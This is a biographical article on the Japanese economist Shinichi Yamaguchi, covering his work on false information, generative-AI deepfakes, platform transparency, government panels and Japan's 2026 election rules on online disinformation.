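*Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech* (2024) is a joint statement whose lead authors were Fujio Toriumi, a professor in the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Engineering, and Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a law professor at Keio. Yamaguchi was one of 15 coauthors from universities, media and advertising companies, and the legal profession. The statement is a set of principles and recommendations, unlike his surveys with Tanihara.

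Its central idea is "information health", which means that people maintain the well-being they want in their information environment. They do this partly through a balanced diet of sources, which gives them some immunity to falsehoods. The attention economy threatens information health because companies earn money by holding people's attention, and shocking content does this well whether or not it is true. Toriumi and colleagues expect generative AI to worsen the problem by making plausible fake news easier to produce in bulk.

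Besides his name on the statement, Yamaguchi's documented contribution is a 2023 survey on online abuse, written with Tanihara and Oshima, which the statement cites. GLOCOM's 2024 report in turn takes up the statement's proposal to label media with the kinds of content they carry, much as food packets list ingredients.

### Avatars and generative AI

Yamaguchi also works in the government's Moonshot Research and Development Program, which looks ahead to 2050. There he studies how cybernetic avatars, which are robots or digital bodies that a person operates from a distance, might change daily life, and what makes people accept or reject such technology. In 2024 he, Oshima and five others wrote a working paper on how avatars and head-mounted displays affect different aspects of well-being. That year he also spoke at a conference on robot ethics about false information in an age of AI and avatars.

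In Yamaguchi's view, people make false information mainly for money or politics, and AI makes it much easier to produce without changing those motives. In his 2023 presentation he described students in North Macedonia who invented stories about the 2016 American election, with some websites earning more than $2,000 a day from advertising. He also gave the example of a Twitter user who passed off AI-generated pictures as drone photographs of the September 2022 floods in Shizuoka Prefecture. To show how little skill this took, he made a convincing disaster picture himself from three English words.

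Yamaguchi predicted that people would use AI to write falsehoods in bulk and automated accounts to post them, and that fake images and videos would flood the internet. He also expected problems beyond social media, such as fraud and forged evidence in court. By November 2024 he was calling this the era of "with fake 2.0", in which anyone can make a deepfake, a realistic fake image or video. His examples included a fake video of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in the style of a news programme. He said that AI-made images and videos were still a limited part of all false information but could increase explosively. In the 2025 essay he lists the social effects of generative AI among his research subjects.

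If a few super-spreaders and ordinary conversation spread most false information, as his survey results suggest, the predicted thousandfold increase in fakes won't mislead a thousand times as many people, because most of the fakes will reach nobody. AI could still do great harm by making the few fakes that do spread more convincing, or by tailoring them to particular audiences.

Generative AI also makes image search, one of the better habits in the 2024 survey, less effective. Searching for an image can expose an old photograph with a false caption, but a newly generated picture has no earlier copy to find. Yamaguchi proposes making deepfake detection tools available to everyone, as the tools for making deepfakes already are. GLOCOM found that most text detectors specialised in English, and called for versions built for Japanese.

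## Government panels, honours and present post

By early 2023 Yamaguchi was sitting on several expert panels at the communications ministry and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, sometimes as chair. Japanese ministries often convene panels of academics, lawyers and business people before they write guidelines or draft bills. Officials usually prepare the agenda and the papers, so membership alone is poor evidence that somebody shaped the outcome. These are his main panels since then:

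| Date | Convened by | Subject | Members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From May 2023 | Cabinet Office | AI strategy (council) | 8 |
| From November 2023 | Communications ministry | Soundness of information in digital space | 18 |
| Until March 2024 | LY Corporation | Democracy in the digital age | 7 |
| By August 2025 | Communications ministry | Problems of information flow in digital space | 9 |
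| By March 2026 | Cabinet Office | AI strategy (expert panel) | 16 |

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida attended the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the council, and most of the other members were engineers, lawyers or company heads. All eight members are also listed as members of the Cabinet Office's later panel, again with Matsuo as chair.

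LY Corporation, a private company, runs the messaging service LINE and the portal Yahoo! Japan. The final report of its panel (2024) lists the chair as Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, the Keio law professor who was a lead author of the statement on information health. Yamamoto was also deputy chair of the communications ministry's 2023 panel. Six members of that panel, including Yamamoto and Yamaguchi, are on the ministry's list for its later panel. Seven of the nine people on that list work in law, and Yamaguchi is the only economist.

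### The 2023 panel on the soundness of information

The ministry's panel first met on 7 November 2023, chaired by George Shishido, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Tokyo. According to the minutes, a senior official asked the members to analyse the problems that generative AI and virtual worlds were creating and to propose concrete measures. Another official reported that platforms had made only limited progress on transparency. He suggested an agenda that included freedom of expression, the right to know, fact-checking, literacy and research.

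Yamaguchi attended this meeting and, according to the minutes of the fourth meeting, the one on 15 December. In October he had spoken at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations conference held that year in Kyoto. His session covered "prebunking" (warning people about a falsehood before they meet it), working with local media, and cutting off the income from false information.

Nine months before the panel met, Yamaguchi (2023) presented *2030年に豊かな情報社会を築くために* to a committee of the ministry's Information and Communications Council. He described what he expected by 2030 and what government, companies and schools should do about it. He expected a flood of AI-made fakes and abuse that would stay at its high level or rise.

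### What he wants from government and platforms

Yamaguchi is wary of laws against false or abusive speech, although his surveys found that many people want them. He fears that a government will first apply such a law narrowly and to good effect, then stretch it. The risk is greatest where the line is hard to draw, as with false information and abuse. He said that governments in Malaysia and Russia, for example, had used false-information laws against critical journalists and opposition politicians.

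How far this argument applies to Japan depends on whether its courts and press would stop a government from applying a law too broadly, and the two examples don't show whether they would. The argument also supports drafting laws narrowly rather than having none. Yamaguchi accepts this, since he wants the authorities to prosecute crimes strictly, partly to deter pranksters, and would consider changing the law as technology develops.

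He mainly wants the government to press platforms to be open about what they do. He admits that ordinary users care little about transparency for its own sake. It is useful because it can show which measures work, so that other services can copy them. Suppose one service asks people to reconsider before posting something abusive, and 20% of them withdraw the post. Other companies could then adopt the prompt, but only if the first publishes the result in enough detail for them to trust it.

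At the panel's first meeting, Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, described a more demanding model, the European Union's Digital Services Act. The act made transparency reports, which American platforms had begun publishing voluntarily, a legal duty. It also requires platforms to explain their decisions on individual posts and give researchers access to data. Yamaguchi's slides do not specify how much of this the law should require.

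He listed measures he would like more services to try. Some services already label doubtful posts or warn users who are about to share an article they haven't opened. Others protect young people by blocking direct messages from strangers, or require commenters to provide a phone number. He also asked platforms to prioritise the results of fact-checks, detect deepfakes and answer users in Japanese, since many of the companies are foreign.

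Yamaguchi's most distinctively economic proposal is that platforms should help stop advertising money from reaching websites that carry false information in Japanese. When people bought a whole newspaper, a publisher had reason to protect its reputation. Readers now reach single articles through social media and search, so a sensational headline can earn more in the short run than years of careful work. The proposal would do nothing about people who lie for political reasons, which he identifies as the other main motive.

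### Fact-checkers, schools and detection tools

In February 2023 the International Fact-Checking Network, which accredits organisations that check claims, had 102 members, none of them Japanese. Yamaguchi blamed a shortage of people and money. He pointed to arrangements abroad, such as a South Korean site, in which foundations or platforms provide money through a university and news organisations do the checking. The funders don't pay the checkers directly, but the checkers still depend on companies whose services carry the claims. By November Japan had gained a signatory, according to the journalism scholar Okumura, another member of the ministry's panel.

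Yamaguchi thinks news organisations should do more fact-checking, because people look to them for it. When GLOCOM asked people where they would find it convenient to check claims about COVID-19 vaccines, 42.3% chose the mass media and 32.6% chose the websites of public bodies. But 30.2% did not particularly want to check anything, and more fact-checks will not easily reach them.

Yamaguchi argues that everyone, including adults, now needs media and information literacy as much as Japanese or mathematics. He wants researchers to test people again after a course to see how long the skills last. He also worries about scale, since Japan has about 20,000 primary schools and 10,000 junior high schools. The teaching material he developed with the ministry comes with a guide that a lecturer can read aloud, so a school doesn't need a specialist. That should make the course much easier to spread, though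 reading from a script is probably not the best way to teach critical judgement.

The detection tools he wants everyone to have are a weaker part of the programme. Isao Echizen, a media-security researcher whose team built a detector of fake faces, told the panel that AI detectors do badly on fakes made by methods they weren't trained on. Publishing a detector's training data would make it more accountable, but forgers could use the data to evade it.

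Yamaguchi also warned against treating abuse as only an internet problem. In a GLOCOM survey, 4.7% of people had suffered abuse online in the past year, while 8.6% had suffered it offline. The survey covered nine kinds of abuse, including threats, insults and sexual demands.

### Objections from business

The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group that attended the ministry's panel as an observer, has repeatedly objected to the direction of the panel's work. In its August 2024 comments on the draft final report, the association complained that the panel had covered too much ground and had never clearly defined "soundness". It also said that the panel should have separated false information from digital advertising, and that it had studied advertising too little to make recommendations.

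Yamaguchi's account of motives is a partial reply. If people invent stories to earn advertising money, advertising is one of the causes of false information, and a panel has reason to consider the two together. The association has a stronger case with fake advertisements that impersonate well-known people, because the advertisement itself is the false information and the remedy is for platforms to screen advertisers.

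The ministry then worked on fake advertisements. A working group of the later panel drafted a guideline under which the ministry would monitor how large platforms screen advertisements and how they remove bad ones, then consider further measures. The association (新経済連盟, 2025) asked whether the guideline would cover all nine companies the ministry had designated as large or only the five that had testified in October 2024, and wanted a study of the advertising market to justify the choice.

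It made the same demand for evidence in its June 2023 comments on online abuse, saying that the government must not rush into regulation without established facts. It cited a ministry study group's finding that echo chambers and filter bubbles, in which people meet mostly views like their own, had so far had limited effects in Japan. Yamaguchi largely shares this dislike of hasty laws. But his case for transparency is strongest here, because the companies hold much of the evidence about their own services. If they needn't disclose it until somebody has proved the harm, nobody may ever be able to prove it.

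### Elections and the books of 2026

The 2024 elections gave Yamaguchi a new reason to write *Enjō de yoron wa tsukurareru* (炎上で世論はつくられる, *Public Opinion Is Created by Online Firestorms*), a Chikuma Shinsho paperback on elections, abuse and generative AI. In his note on the book, he says that excitement on social media had begun to affect how people voted, as short clips spread without their context. The title can be reconciled with his earlier warning that online opinion isn't public opinion if a small, unrepresentative group of posters can still change what the public thinks. That influence is much harder to show than the group's small size.

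Asahi Shimbun Publications published Yamaguchi's *Uso de michite iku shakai* (嘘で満ちていく社会, "A Society Filling Up with Lies") in June 2026. According to the National Diet Library's catalogue, the book uses recent cases and data to explain how false information and conspiracy theories spread, and how people unknowingly help spread them. Toyo Keizai's July 2026 profile of Yamaguchi mentions another book, for parents and children to read together before the child gets a smartphone.

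On 15 July 2026 he published an article on foreign interference in Toyo Keizai Online. It appears to draw on the June book, since the book's publisher supplied the photograph. He describes foreign interference as having become a realistic prospect in the 2025 upper house election, warns about manipulation by AI and automated accounts, and proposes institutional remedies. The "traces" of foreign involvement mentioned in the headline are not evidence that it changed any votes.

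Two days earlier the Diet had enacted new rules for elections, after talks among lawmakers from several parties. The rules amend the election law and the law on online platforms, and take effect on 1 March 2027. Akinai (2026) explains in *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案* that they require the nine designated companies, among them Google, LY Corporation, Meta, TikTok and X, to reduce the harm that false or distorted information does to fair elections and to publish a yearly report on what they have done. Anyone who distributes AI-made or AI-altered images online as campaign material must label them. On 23 October the ministry published a draft guideline with recommended measures in nine areas, including ending payments to some accounts, warning users about AI-generated images and moving falsehoods down the page. Companies may choose among these measures, and the guideline doesn't require them to delete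 particular posts. The law sets no penalty for a poor choice of measures, but a company that defies an order to publish its report faces a fine of up to 100 million yen.

Kazunori Kawamura, a Takushoku University professor who sits on a study group at the ministry, considered the bill a stopgap. Just after the lower house passed it on 26 June, he told J-CAST News (2026) that nobody can police false information without a standard for what counts as false. He said Japanese and foreign companies would interpret their duties differently, and a company might struggle to explain why one politician's video was fake and another's acceptable. He wanted election authorities, police and platforms to work together.

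The draft guideline addresses part of this. It recommends that platforms share information with election authorities and open a contact point for candidates. It gives no examples of harmful information, because companies might delete too much of the kinds it named and ignore others. Yoshimasa Hayashi, then the communications minister, likewise told Toyo Keizai Online in September that the government could not step in and declare something misinformation. Yamaguchi's worry about the slippery slope is similar. Kawamura's objection is still reasonable, because the nine companies may well each apply a different standard, though their yearly reports should make the differences easier to see.

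Several of the recommended measures resemble what Yamaguchi proposed in 2023, especially those on money, fact-checks and deepfakes. The resemblance doesn't show that he influenced them. A ministry study group had already recommended fact-checking, transparency and literacy education in August 2022, and the duty on platforms came from the lawmakers' talks.

### Honours and outside work

By February 2023 Yamaguchi had won the KDDI Foundation Award in the contribution category and the Takamiya Award of the Academic Association for Organizational Science, a Japanese society for research on organisations and management. He had also received the Telecommunications Advancement Foundation's award and had twice won the paper award of the Japan Society of Information and Communication Research.

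At the time, he was also a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo, a post his Nippon.com profile still listed in May 2024, and taught part-time at Waseda Business School, Chuo University and Toyo Eiwa University. He was a director of the Japan Risk Communication Association and senior economist at the company Economics Design. He sat on the advisory boards of GREE, a mobile games company, and Mercari, an online marketplace, and advised Siemple, which helps companies deal with online crises. According to another profile, he has also advised the Japan Agency for Marine-Earth Science and Technology.

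In July 2026 he was still teaching at Waseda and advising Siemple. By then he had also become a digital communications fellow of the Tokyo Metropolitan Government and a member of Nippon Television's programme review council. His government work also included panels at the education ministry and the Fair Trade Commission, which enforces competition law.

Some of these connections matter when he gives advice on platforms. None of the companies he is known to advise is among the nine that the new election rules cover, but two of the nine have other ties to him: Google has helped pay for his research, and LY Corporation chose him for its panel on democracy.

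Yamaguchi is now a professor at GLOCOM. His essay for Keio of 16 April 2025 listed him as an associate professor, and his note on the Chikuma book, published on 18 March 2026, listed him as a professor, so he was promoted between those dates. KAKEN lists him as an associate professor for 2026, but that entry seems to be out of date.
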